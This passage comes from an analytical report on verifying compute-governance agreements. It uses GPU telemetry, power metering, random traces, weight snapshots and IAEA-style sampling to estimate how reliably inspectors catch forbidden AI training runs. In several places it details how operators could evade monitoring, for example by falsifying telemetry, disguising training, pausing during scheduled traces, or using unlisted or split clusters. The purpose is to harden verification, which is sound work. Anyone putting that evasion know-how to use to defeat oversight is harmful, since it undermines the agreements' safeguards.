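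The best defense against false reports is to compare several sources. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator facing monitors on the chip, across the cluster and at the building would have to deceive all of them at once. Rough figures indicate when this would work. If 5,000 accelerators report an idle draw of 100 watts while really using 700, the false reports conceal 3 megawatts. At a site with 20,000 accelerators that average 500 watts, this is 30% of their total power, and an independent meter would reveal it immediately. Across a million such accelerators it is only 0.6%, which could easily fall within measurement error. The inspector should therefore compare readings building by building, or even rack by rack.

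A power meter would not help if the operator reported its power use honestly but lied about what the power was used for. The inspector would then have to re-run some of the declared work or look at the network traffic.

The sources also have to be independent. If three monitors each miss a hidden run 30% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If all three take their readings from the same NVIDIA driver, one false report could deceive all three. For the sake of independence, Baker and colleagues include people among their six layers of verification, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. The published credits for three well-known AI models name between 287 and 1,254 contributors each, and deceiving several monitors would probably require still more people.

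A more modest reply is that operators could start sharing telemetry voluntarily before any agreement exists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues include voluntary telemetry in the continuous monitoring they want as the first layer of a future treaty, alongside data on electricity and chip exports. Publicly funded clusters would be a sensible place to begin, since they have real workloads and fewer secrets to protect. Researchers would then have many records of known training and known serving on the same kinds of machines.

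That would make recognition more accurate and would show how often innocent work looks suspicious. It would not answer the trust objection, because the operators who volunteered would be the ones nobody was worried about. There is also some danger that governments would accept voluntary reports as a substitute for verification.

Confidentiality remains the hardest objection to meet. Reduced reports and secure areas for analysis help, but comparing more sources means collecting more information about the operator. The working draft proposes keeping the raw data inside the building and releasing only hashes and agreed results, which requires equipment that does not exist yet.

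### A trial on a production cluster

A trial could settle much of this dispute. Rahman and Tajdari tested nodes of up to eight data-centre GPUs, and Kimpson tested one. Neither experiment shows what would happen if an outside team tried to inspect thousands of accelerators while they served real customers. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which one group tries to defeat a system so that others can repair it.

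A useful trial would combine the two. An independent team would run the collection and draw the machines from its own list. A separate group from the operator would hide training runs of various sizes among the ordinary work, on dates that the inspectors did not know. The team would have several things to measure:

- how often a selected machine returns a complete record, and how long it takes;
- how often ordinary serving raises a false alarm;
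- whether the operator's counters agree with independent power meters;
- how much an expert could learn about the operator's models from the reports.

A few hundred requests would be enough for the first of these. If 300 randomly chosen machines all returned complete records, the inspectors could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1%, at least if the operator behaved the same way afterwards.

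The inspectors should search for the hidden runs first with the operator's own telemetry, then with the meters and taps. If the telemetry exposed nearly all the runs, even when the hiding group was free to falsify it, the sceptics would have to concede much of their case. If the inspectors found the runs only with independent hardware, governments would know they had to pay for that hardware before relying on an agreement. The hiding group would need a real incentive to win. The existing evidence is weak because it comes almost entirely from people who wanted the profiler to work, and a half-hearted attempt to hide the runs would produce evidence with the same weakness.

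## What a single sample can show about the workload

Even if an agreement guaranteed that every record reaching the inspector was genuine, the inspector would still have to recognise training in those records. Whether this is possible depends on how long a sample lasts and how much detail it contains. Supporters of random sampling, continuous counters and short traces disagree about both.

### Window length and step length

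The optimizer update is a clear sign of training, but a short window can easily miss it. If a training step lasts *s* seconds and the update takes *u* of them, a window of *w* seconds that opens at a random moment overlaps the update with probability

min(1, (*w* + *u*) / *s*)

because the window has to open either during the update or in the *w* seconds before it. To contain the whole update, the window has to open within a narrower span of *w* − *u* seconds, so the probability falls to min(1, (*w* − *u*) / *s*).

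*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives unusually complete timings for a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 2,048 GPUs, a training step took 19.926 seconds, of which the optimizer took 0.29. The formulas then give:

| Window | Overlaps the update | Contains the whole update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6% | 4% |
| 5 seconds | 27% | 24% |
| 10 seconds | 52% | 49% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 100% |

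The shortest window certain to contain a complete update is *s* + *u*, or about 20.2 seconds.

A one-second sample can still be useful if it is detailed. By the same timings, the phases that include backward passes take about 16.4 of the 19.9 seconds, so a one-second trace with kernel names would probably show a backward pass. A single power reading would show only that the GPU was busy.

Other runs of this size seem to have steps of similar length. DeepSeek's figures imply 250–280 billion calculations per token (a word or part of a word), depending on how one counts part of the model's work. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives benchmark figures for the same model on 1,024 NVIDIA H100s, with 8,192 sequences of about 4,000 tokens in each step and 368 trillion calculations a second on each GPU. Dividing the calculations in a step by the GPUs' combined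 speed gives a step of roughly 22–25 seconds.

Smaller runs can be very different. *DMuon-2* (2026) reports a step of 0.47 seconds on 64 GPUs, with an update of only 6.5 milliseconds. A one-second window covers about two of these steps and always contains a complete update. In another configuration, also on 64 GPUs, the optimizer takes 0.30 seconds of a 1.18-second step, or about a quarter.

The choice of optimizer also matters in large runs. *Dion3* (2026) estimates that the main calculation in Muon, a recent optimizer, takes 2% of training time in an optimistic case based on the model Kimi K2, and 17% in a different set-up. If that calculation took 17% of a 20-second step, a one-second window would overlap it 22% of the time.

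Serving steps are much shorter than training steps. The 30-second windows that Wang and colleagues used at Alibaba contained a median of over 700 inference steps, whereas a window of that length would cover one and a half steps of the DeepSeek run.

The readings also have to be close enough together to catch the update. If each reading covers only an instant, 30 readings taken once a second would fall within DeepSeek's update 0.44 times on average, so they would often miss it. Facebook's log, with an entry every ten seconds, would have about two entries per step. The phase markers that Zhou and colleagues use in ARGUS avoid this problem because they time each update directly.

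### Recognising training from coarse readings

Readings taken once a second have nonetheless done surprisingly well in experiments. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 workloads on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and Rahman and Tajdari disguised nearly half of them as something else.

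Their classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. It uses average power and utilisation, and how the readings vary and repeat over time. With 30-second windows, it was right 98.21% of the time, identifying 98.9% of training correctly and misclassifying 3.06% of other work as training. Accuracy was almost as high with five-second windows, at 98.15%, which suggests that the classifier seldom needed data from a whole long step.

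The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate. Classifiers fitted to a single consumer GPU did much worse and often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. An inspector would therefore want reference recordings from several types of data-centre machine.

Disguised training was harder to recognise. The classifier detected 43–87% of the training under the most difficult disguises when it had no examples of them to learn from. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to be the hardest thing to disguise. But the inspector doesn't know how many tokens a GPU has processed, and a GPU that serves three times as many tokens as another trains on could use about as much energy.

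Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took much faster measurements. They clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4–21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

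The optimizer update stood out most. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the GPU's memory speed limits the update, which would leave the arithmetic units less busy and briefly lower the power draw. Reducing the probe's rate to about 39,000 readings a second had little effect on accuracy, but that is still far faster than the once-a-second readings from NVIDIA's management software.

Every training recording Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete optimizer update, which is the main reason for caution. Some runs accumulated gradients over several small batches before each update, and for these they chose the number of batches so that the whole cycle fitted into five seconds. In his tests with a current probe, Kimpson similarly counted a five-second window as training only if it contained a complete update, and he left windows with part of an update out of his detection rates. These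 are sensible ways to find out what an update looks like. But a five-second window on the DeepSeek run would contain a complete update only 24% of the time, so neither study shows how often such a short sample would expose a run of that size.

False alarms depend heavily on what the permitted work is. Serving a language model has two phases: prefill, in which the model reads the prompt, and decode, in which it writes the answer. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, much as training does. Kimpson ran his own recordings through two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labeled every window of prefill as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4% of them, but it completely missed a training run that shared the GPU with inference. So a classifier can have a low average false-alarm rate and still raise an alarm every time on one type of permitted work.

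Kimpson's detector learned only from permitted work, so an alarm means the work is undeclared but not necessarily training. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run that discarded its updates and so never changed the model.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes the opposite approach, in which a verifier learns only what training looks like. After learning from power readings of Llama models in training, it recognised the training of Qwen models as similar. Inference and the training of an image classifier were clearly different, while the training of BERT, an older language model, fell near the boundary. Kimpson's method would suit an agreement under which operators declare every job. An inspector would need something closer to this second method if the agreement banned certain training but let other work go undeclared.

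An inspector could also sample the power draw of a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a site whose power rises while its GPUs compute and falls while they exchange gradients. Their detector tracks this cycle even when its frequency drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

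The simulated rhythm repeats every 0.7–2 seconds, and the detector searches for cycles of about 0.6–3.3 seconds. A 20-second step is far outside that range, although shorter patterns within the step might still show up. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real facility. They also warn that bulk inference, or a group of servers that only does prefill, could produce a similar rhythm.

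### Generation phases in reinforcement learning

The training in these hardware experiments mostly updates the weights every few seconds or faster. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning and other skills after its initial training, can go much longer between updates. A typical cycle has four stages:

1. The model generates answers to a batch of tasks.
2. A program scores the answers.
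3. Forward and backward passes calculate how to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the optimizer updates the weights.
4. The copies of the model that generate answers receive the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

Generating answers takes only forward passes. A GPU at that stage looks much like one that serves users, even in a detailed trace.

How much this lowers an inspector's sensitivity depends on how much of the run is generation and on whether the same GPUs do both generation and updating. Suppose a cycle lasts 300 seconds, with 240 for generation and 60 for updating. If the same GPUs do both, a 30-second window overlaps the updating phase with probability (30 + 60)/300, or 30%. Some developers instead use separate GPUs for the two jobs so that both can run at once. If 80% of the GPUs generate and 20% update, a random sample has a 20% chance of landing on an updating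 GPU.

The table assumes that the inspector recognises 95% of the updating phases that a window touches. The shares are also assumed, since the real ones depend on the model, the tasks and the hardware.

| Share of the run that is generation | Sensitivity, same GPUs, 30-second window | Sensitivity, separate GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 48% |
| 80% | 29% | 19% |
| 90% | 19% | 10% |

When the same GPUs do both jobs, the inspector can use longer windows. In the example, a 240-second window would always overlap the updating phase. Longer windows don't help when separate GPUs do the two jobs, because a GPU that only generates never runs a backward pass.

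The inspector could instead look for frequent weight transfers. GPUs that generate text for reinforcement learning have to receive new weights after every update or every few updates, which for a model of 70 billion weights means 140 gigabytes each time. A server running a finished model has little reason to reload it every five minutes. Where the text goes might also reveal the training run, because most text from a commercial server is sent to users off site, while text from reinforcement learning can stay inside. The inspector could also sample several GPUs from the same job at once. If 20% of a large job's GPUs are updating, ten chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one that is updating (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But the inspector would first have to know which GPUs belonged to the job.

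Of these experiments, Kimpson's recordings of training mixed with inference are the closest to reinforcement learning. His detector flagged every training window, even when the training process had only a quarter of the GPU's time. But each of those windows contained a complete update of a small model, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would perform during generation phases that last for minutes.

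### Sensitivity and false alarms

An inspector can miss a forbidden run when examining a sample, or mistake permitted work for a forbidden run. The sensitivity, *q*, is the probability that a sample from a forbidden run raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that a sample of permitted work raises one.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden run | Correct alarm: *q* | Miss: 1 − *q* |
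| Permitted work | False alarm: *f* | Correct all-clear: 1 − *f* |

Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest a *q* of 98.9% and an *f* of 3.06%, but only if the agreement forbids all training, because they count fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with a relatively small amount of extra training) as training. If the agreement bans only large runs, an alarm on permitted fine-tuning would be a false alarm.

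Suppose a forbidden run occupies 0.5% of the earlier fleet of a million accelerators, permitted fine-tuning occupies another 10%, and serving and other work occupy the rest. The inspector takes 10,000 random samples and applies a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates.

| Work sampled | Samples | Alarms | After removing declared jobs | After a second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden run | 50 | 49 | 49 | 47 |
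| Permitted fine-tuning | 1,000 | 989 | 49 | 47 |
| Other permitted work | 8,950 | 274 | 274 | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,312 | 372 | 97 |
| Share of alarms from the forbidden run | | 4% | 13% | 48% |

At first, 96% of the alarms are false. Most of the false alarms come from fine-tuning, which the classifier correctly identifies as training, as Rahman and Tajdari designed it to do. But the false-alarm rate that matters to the inspector is 1,263 out of 9,950, or about 13%, four times the published figure.

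The inspector can set aside most of these alarms if operators register their fine-tuning jobs in advance, along with the accelerators they will use. If the register covers 95% of the fine-tuning, 372 alarms remain after the inspector removes those that match a registered job. Because an operator could split the forbidden run into small registered jobs, the inspector should also check some registered jobs at random, mainly to see whether they are as small as the operator claims and whether supposedly separate jobs exchange gradients.

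The inspector can then take a 30-second trace from each of the 372 accelerators, only about three hours of recording in total. The last column assumes that 95% of training and 1% of other work is classified as training from these traces. Nearly all of the 97 remaining alarms are real training, and about half come from the forbidden run. To separate that half from the undeclared fine-tuning, the inspector still has to find out how many accelerators each job uses.

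This calculation assumes that the job is still running when the inspector returns and that the two samples' errors are independent. A second power reading would probably repeat a false alarm caused by prefill, so a trace is a better second sample.

The first sample should be sensitive, since a second can remove false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability of training, so an inspector can lower the alarm threshold to catch more training runs, though this requires more follow-up. The agreement should also state that an alarm is not an accusation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

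Reinforcement learning would make these numbers worse. If the forbidden run used separate GPUs for training and for generating text, with 80% of them generating text, only about 10 of its 50 samples would raise a correct alarm at first, compared with 49 in the table. The inspector would still have 1,263 false alarms.

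## How many samples catch a training run, and what they cost

In the last example, 50 of the inspector's 10,000 samples landed on the forbidden run, but one recognised sample is enough to start an investigation. A short calculation gives the smallest number of samples likely to include such a sample.

### The chance of missing a run

The calculation uses three quantities:

- λ (lambda), the average number of times a day that the inspector traces each GPU, at random moments;
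- *q*, the sensitivity of each trace;
- *G*, the size of the run in GPU-days.

The run receives λ*G* traces on average, and the inspector recognises λ*qG* of them. The actual number varies by chance, and the inspector fails if it is zero. To find out how likely that is, divide the run into *m* equal slices, each so short that it almost never receives more than one trace. A slice produces a recognised trace with probability λ*qG*/*m*. If the slices are independent, the probability that none of them does is (1 − λ*qG*/*m*)^*m*. As the slices get shorter and *m* grows, this approaches

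probability of missing the run = e^(−λ*qG*)

A detection probability of 95% leaves a 5% chance of missing the run, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%. So λ*qG* has to be 3, which gives

λ = 3 / (*qG*)

To be 95% sure of getting at least one recognised trace, the inspector has to plan for an average of three. The inspector therefore needs 3*F*/(*qG*) traces a day from a fleet of *F* GPUs.

The formula contains the run's GPU-days but not its length or its number of GPUs, so an operator gains nothing by spreading the run over more days. A run on 10,000 GPUs for 30 days and a run on 2,500 GPUs for 120 days both use 300,000 GPU-days. The longer run receives a quarter as many traces per day but lasts four times as long. Running the GPUs at half speed to make them look less busy would be worse for the operator, because the run would use twice as many GPU-days.

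The 95% chance of detection applies to the whole run, and an alarm near the end may come too late because, as Shavit points out, the operator can copy the weights undetectably once training has finished. An inspector who wants to catch the run in its first tenth has only *G*/10 GPU-days to sample, so λ has to be ten times as high for the same 95% chance. At the original rate, the chance of catching the run that early is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%, and it reaches 50% when the run is 23% complete.

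### Runs of different sizes

The next figures are arithmetic on assumed values. Each GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, and the forbidden run needs 10²⁵ in total:

- calculations per GPU per day = 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 = 3.46 × 10¹⁹
- *G* = 10²⁵ / (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 290,000 GPU-days

An operator could finish this run in 30 days on about 9,650 GPUs. If the inspector recognises half the traces taken from it (*q* = 0.5), λ is 3/(0.5 × 290,000), or about 0.00002 traces per GPU per day. At that rate, each GPU would be traced about once every 130 years on average, and a fleet of one million GPUs would produce about 21 traces a day.

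The inspector takes about 620 traces in the 30 days. The run occupies almost 1% of the fleet, so about six of the traces come from it, and the inspector recognises three of those.

Smaller runs need many more traces, and so does a lower sensitivity:

| Calculations in the run | GPU-days | Traces a day, *q* = 0.5 | Traces a day, *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 21 | 104 |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 207 | 1,040 |
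| 10²³ | 2,900 | 2,070 | 10,400 |

The inspector could expect a sensitivity of roughly 0.1 for a reinforcement-learning run that uses 90% of its GPUs only to generate text. The formula multiplies λ by *q*, so a better classifier can substitute for a higher sampling rate. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the number of traces needed by four-fifths.

The detection probability falls gradually for runs smaller than the inspector planned for. At 21 traces a day and *q* = 0.5, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ calculations has a 59% chance of detection, a run of 10²⁴ has 26%, and a run of 10²³ has 3%. An agreement with a limit of 10²⁵ would therefore also somewhat discourage legal runs a little below it.

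### Shavit's formula for saved snapshots

Shavit worked out a similar formula in 2023 for a different kind of evidence, the fingerprints of model weights that each chip would save at random moments. The inspector later examines *s* randomly chosen chips in each monitoring period:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H*/*aTC*)(1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × *T*ₘ/*T*

The terms are:

- *p*, the detection probability that the inspector wants;
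- *H*, the number of calculations in the run;
- *a*, the number of calculations a chip can do in a day;
- *T*, the length of the run in days, so that *H*/*aT* is the smallest number of chips that could finish it in time;
- *C*, the number of chips the operator owns, so that *H*/*aTC* is the run's share of them;
- *T*ₘ, the length of a monitoring period in days;
- *f*, the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day, so that 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ) is the probability that it saves at least one in a monitoring period.

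The run's share times this last probability is the chance that one randomly chosen chip exposes the run. The ratio of logarithms is the number of chips the inspector must draw to expose the run with probability *p*. If the run lasts several monitoring periods, the factor *T*ₘ/*T* divides the draws among them.

One row of Shavit's table concerns a projected model, Chinchilla-280B, that needs 9.9 × 10²⁴ calculations. The operator owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and the inspector wants a detection probability of 90%. The calculation goes as follows:

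1. The run needs about 115,000 chip-days, so it occupies 3,819 chips for 30 days, or 3.82% of the total.
2. A chip has saved at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95.0%.
3. One randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run with probability 0.0382 × 0.950, or 3.63%.
4. The inspector needs log(0.1)/log(0.9637), or 62.3 chips every 30 days. That is about 758 a year.

Shavit's table gives 771. The difference comes from replacing log(1 − *x*) with −*x*, which is a good approximation only when *x* is small. The error hardly matters here, but it matters more for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ calculations, which would occupy almost half the chips. The table gives 60 examinations a year for that run, and the full formula gives about 45.

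The hardware figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also assume that every chip runs at full speed, so the run uses as few chips as possible and is hardest to catch. At 40% of full speed, Chinchilla-280B would need about 9,550 chips, and the inspector would need about 295 examinations a year. However, Shavit notes that faster chips and more efficient training methods increase the number of samples needed to catch a model of a given capability.

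The formula also doesn't guarantee detection of runs just above the legal limit. If *H* is the limit, a snapshot from the first *H* calculations doesn't prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2*H*. An inspector who wants the same promise for runs of 10²⁵ calculations or more has to use 5 × 10²⁴ as *H* in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of chips to examine. Live traces have the same problem, because a trace from the first week can show training but not how long the operator plans to continue.

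### A saved log and a live trace

For the Chinchilla-280B run, reaching 90% would take 121 live traces with *q* = 0.5 over 30 days, or about four a day, compared with 62 examinations of saved logs. The two methods differ much less in these counts than in when they work.

If the inspector arrives five days after the run has ended, 63 examinations still have a 90% chance of exposing it, because the fingerprints remain on the chips. Live traces will find nothing, however many the inspector takes, because each covers only the time during which it is recorded, perhaps 30 seconds. A saved log covers weeks.

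Nuclear plant inspectors face the same distinction. In *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021) calculate the probability of detecting misuse of a plant within *T* days of when the misuse starts, where *T* is how long the signs of it last. Signs of a training run can last in a saved log for months after training stops, while live traces disappear immediately.

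Saved logs also make an operator more likely to be caught if it uses more chips to finish a run quickly. If the operator did the same run in three days on 38,194 chips, each chip would have only a 26% chance of saving a snapshot, but the run would use ten times as many chips. The same 62 examinations would then have a 99.8% chance of detecting the run. Shavit proves that splitting a run among more chips never lowers the chance of detection. Using fewer chips for longer helps the operator slightly, but in the cases Shavit calculated, even making the run 100 times as long reduced the detection probability by less than 5%.

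The log's firmware, however, has to work on every monitored chip for months before the inspector looks at any of them. Someone also has to examine the chosen chips physically, whereas the inspector can request a live trace remotely.

### Detection goals for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, has long experience of this kind of sampling. Its inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. To decide how many of *N* similar containers to measure, it uses the formula

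*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

rounded up to a whole number. Here β is the acceptable probability of missing a diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of containers that a state would have to empty to obtain the amount of concern. For plutonium that amount is 8 kilograms, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity because the possibility of making a nuclear explosive from it cannot be excluded.

If a store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, the state has to empty four to divert 8 kilograms. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20% (low), 50% (medium) or 90% (high). To reach those probabilities for this store, inspectors have to measure 55, 160 or 438 containers, respectively.

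The formula assumes sampling without replacement, so inspectors never draw the same container twice. If they could, they would need 575 measurements instead of 438 to reach 90%. The difference is large because the sample includes almost half the containers. It would be negligible for 620 traces in a fleet of a million GPUs.

Sampling GPUs without replacement over a whole month would be a mistake, because a GPU that served users on Monday can train a model on Tuesday. If the inspector never returned to the same GPU, the operator could safely move the forbidden run onto machines the inspector had already traced.

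The IAEA also separates the probability of selecting a falsified container from the probability of identifying it, which corresponds to *q*. Its formula covers only selection, so if inspectors measured 438 containers with a method that identified an empty one half the time, the detection probability would be about 63%, not 90%. The formula for GPUs already includes *q*.

Detecting a large training run with high probability, by the IAEA's standards, takes few traces. Under the earlier assumptions of 10²⁵ calculations, one million GPUs and *q* = 0.5, the IAEA's three levels require about 1.5, 5 and 16 traces a day, and 99% requires 32. These numbers are low because the run occupies thousands of machines, and a trace from any of them can reveal it.

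Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, discuss the European Union's stores for spent nuclear fuel, where the number of unannounced IAEA inspections appears to be set so that each store has at least a 20% chance of an inspection in a given year. Germany had 16 such stores, and four inspections a year gave each a chance of about 21%. Avenhaus and Krieger remark that the agreement behind the rule gives no justification for the 20% figure.

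The more quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon, the sooner the IAEA aims to detect the diversion. It estimates that this conversion would take 7–10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. An agreement on AI could set its detection deadline in the same way. If a forbidden run lasts 30 days and the finished model is usable at once, the deadline has to fall well within those 30 days, which is a reason to choose the higher sampling rate that catches a run in its first tenth.

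The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Twenty-one traces a day come to about 7,600 a year, though a 30-second remote trace is much less work than a visit to a reactor. Shavit's method would need more people. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ calculations would take 232,000 physical examinations a year in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 examinations per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

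### Unannounced inspections

Nuclear inspectors turned to random inspections partly to save money. In *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, Sanborn and Lu trace the idea to the early 1980s, when the IAEA had a growing number of facilities to inspect on a fixed budget. *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* describes a plan that meets set targets for detection and timeliness while intruding less on the plant's work. The inspections are more effective because they are unpredictable and more intensive.

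Ordinary statistics is not quite enough to plan such visits because a cheating operator also plans, so researchers have turned to game theory. *Unannounced inspection for integrated safeguards* (Canty and Avenhaus, 2001) took a theoretical approach to the subject, and Avenhaus and Krieger later worked out how the best timing depends on the inspector's aim. An inspector who is "playing for time" wants to detect a violation as early as possible, while one with a "critical time" has to detect it before a deadline.

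Their results show how much time an operator gains by watching for inspections. Suppose a facility has one unannounced inspection a year, at any moment the inspector chooses, and a thorough check at the end of the year, and neither ever misses a violation. If the operator and inspector both choose their dates in advance and choose well, the expected time to detection is about 4.4 months. If the operator can wait to see whether the inspection has happened before starting a violation, the expected time rises to six months. With two inspections a year, the figures are about 2.6 and four months.

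Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, point out that an operator who knows the exact number of inspections is no longer deterred after the last one. They compare this with a scheme in which the operator knows only the average number, so another inspection is always possible, but warn that this second scheme may take more effort.

Random traces at a rate λ belong to the second scheme, because the inspector might trace a GPU again a minute after the last trace. A fixed quota of 21 randomly timed traces a day would be slightly worse, because an operator who could observe every trace would know after the twenty-first that no more would come that day. The operator would then have about an hour, on average, before traces could resume. With one randomly timed visit a month, this gap would average about two weeks.

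The same work offers a way to choose the detection probability. Krieger and Avenhaus assume that an operator gains *d* from undetected cheating, loses *b* if caught, and gets nothing for obeying the rules. With a detection probability *P*, cheating has a negative expected value if

*P* > *d* / (*b* + *d*)

Cheating is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 19 times the penalty at *P* = 95%, or more than a quarter of the penalty at *P* = 20%. A government that saw a secret AI model as decisive for its security might put *d* very high, and no sampling rate would then substitute for a serious penalty.

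### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that traces are independent and that each has a chance of exposing the run. Several ordinary arrangements break these assumptions, and the real detection probability can then be far below 95%.

A request may return traces from all eight GPUs in a server, which usually run the same job. If the inspector counts these as eight samples and so makes fewer requests, the 620 traces come from only about 78 servers. On average, 0.75 of those servers are in the forbidden run. The detection probability is then at most 53%, and it is 31% if the inspector recognises either all eight traces from a server or none of them. Counting each server as one sample and requesting 21 servers a day is safer.

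Choosing whole buildings is worse still. Suppose the fleet fills 100 buildings of 10,000 GPUs each, the run is in one of them, and each day the inspector takes traces from one building chosen at random. Over 30 days, the inspector has only a 26% chance of choosing the right building at least once.

An operator can pause the training run during any trace that follows a timetable, so only unpredictable traces can detect it. If four-fifths of the 21 daily traces come at known times, the detection probability falls to 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%.

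Only GPU-days on listed machines count towards *G*. If 70% of the run takes place on unlisted machines, the detection probability drops from 95% to 59%, and if all of it does, the probability is zero.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes one way to avoid registration. MIRI had proposed an agreement under which owners would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, but an operator might still collect thousands of GPUs in smaller clusters and connect them over the internet. MIRI chose the agreement's limit on connection speed partly to prevent this, but later found that the definition of a cluster still left a loophole. It now proposes to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory as well. MIRI estimates that a secret run would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.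 To find any remaining secret runs, it relies on tracking chips from the start of the agreement, on whistleblowers, and on inspections of suspicious sites.

A similar problem arises if several operators share one run. If ten operators each do a tenth of it and the inspector samples only one of them, the detection probability is 26%. Shavit proposes treating all operators as a single fleet. If the inspector samples every operator at the same rate per GPU, dividing the run among them doesn't change the detection probability.

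A sensitivity of 0.5 can mean that each trace has an even chance of exposing any run, or that the inspector always recognises half of all possible runs and never recognises the other half, perhaps because of an unfamiliar training method or a good disguise. In the second case, the detection probability is about 50%, and taking ten times as many traces would not raise it. This is probably the most dangerous failure, because the inspector sees only clean results. The red-team trials described earlier could reveal it if the group hiding the runs invented its own disguises.

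### Delay in synchronised jobs

The cost of a trace depends on what the traced GPU is doing. If the GPU works alone and a 30-second trace slows it by 7%, it loses 2.1 seconds of work. The 7% is an assumption, close to the most that Alibaba's engineers measured on servers answering users. If the GPU belongs to a synchronised job on 10,000 GPUs, all the others may have to wait for it:

30 seconds × 0.07 × 10,000 GPUs = 21,000 GPU-seconds ≈ 6 GPU-hours

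This estimate is close to an upper limit for the slowdown, because the other GPUs may have some slack, but it leaves out any pause when the profiler starts or stops. Two large jobs at Alibaba stopped for about 20 seconds after engineers profiled every GPU. If tracing one GPU caused the same pause in a 10,000-GPU job, the slowdown and pause together would take up about 61 GPU-hours. An agreement should therefore require a test of single-GPU traces on a large job before it sets a sampling rate.

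Saving snapshots can also slow training, as Shavit acknowledges, because every synchronised chip may have to wait while one saves its weights. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a job on 10,000 chips would save 1,000 snapshots a day. If each froze the whole job for one second, the job would lose about 1.2% of its time. The same job would receive only about one live trace every five days at the rate calculated for a run of 10²⁵ calculations. Halving the number of snapshots would halve the lost time, but the inspector would need to examine about 22% more chips to compensate.

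### Random traces and continuous recording

The next table compares the overhead and data volume of sampled traces and continuous recording for a fleet of a million GPUs. It is based on *q* = 0.5 and the pessimistic assumption that every trace lands on a synchronised job of 10,000 GPUs and wastes 6 GPU-hours. A 30-second trace takes up 278 megabytes, the highest figure from Alibaba. For continuous recording, the table uses an overhead of 2%, the upper limit that Tencent reported for ARGUS, and the data volume of ARGUS's summaries, scaled up to the larger fleet.

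| Scheme | Traces a day | GPU-days lost per day | Data per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traces, for a run of 10²⁵ | 21 | 5 | 6 gigabytes |
| Random traces, for the first tenth of that run | 207 | 50 | 58 gigabytes |
| Random traces, for a run of 10²³ | 2,070 | 500 | 580 gigabytes |
| Continuous recording | n/a | 20,000 | 400 terabytes |

Continuous recording therefore takes up the equivalent of 20,000 GPUs, about $600 million of hardware at $30,000 each. Using random traces to look for a run of 10²⁵ calculations takes up the equivalent of five GPUs, or $150,000 of hardware.

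There is a run size at which the two schemes cost the same. If each trace wastes *c* GPU-days, random traces cost 3*Fc*/(*qG*) GPU-days a day, and continuous recording costs 0.02*F*. The size of the fleet cancels out, which leaves

*G* = 150*c* / *q*

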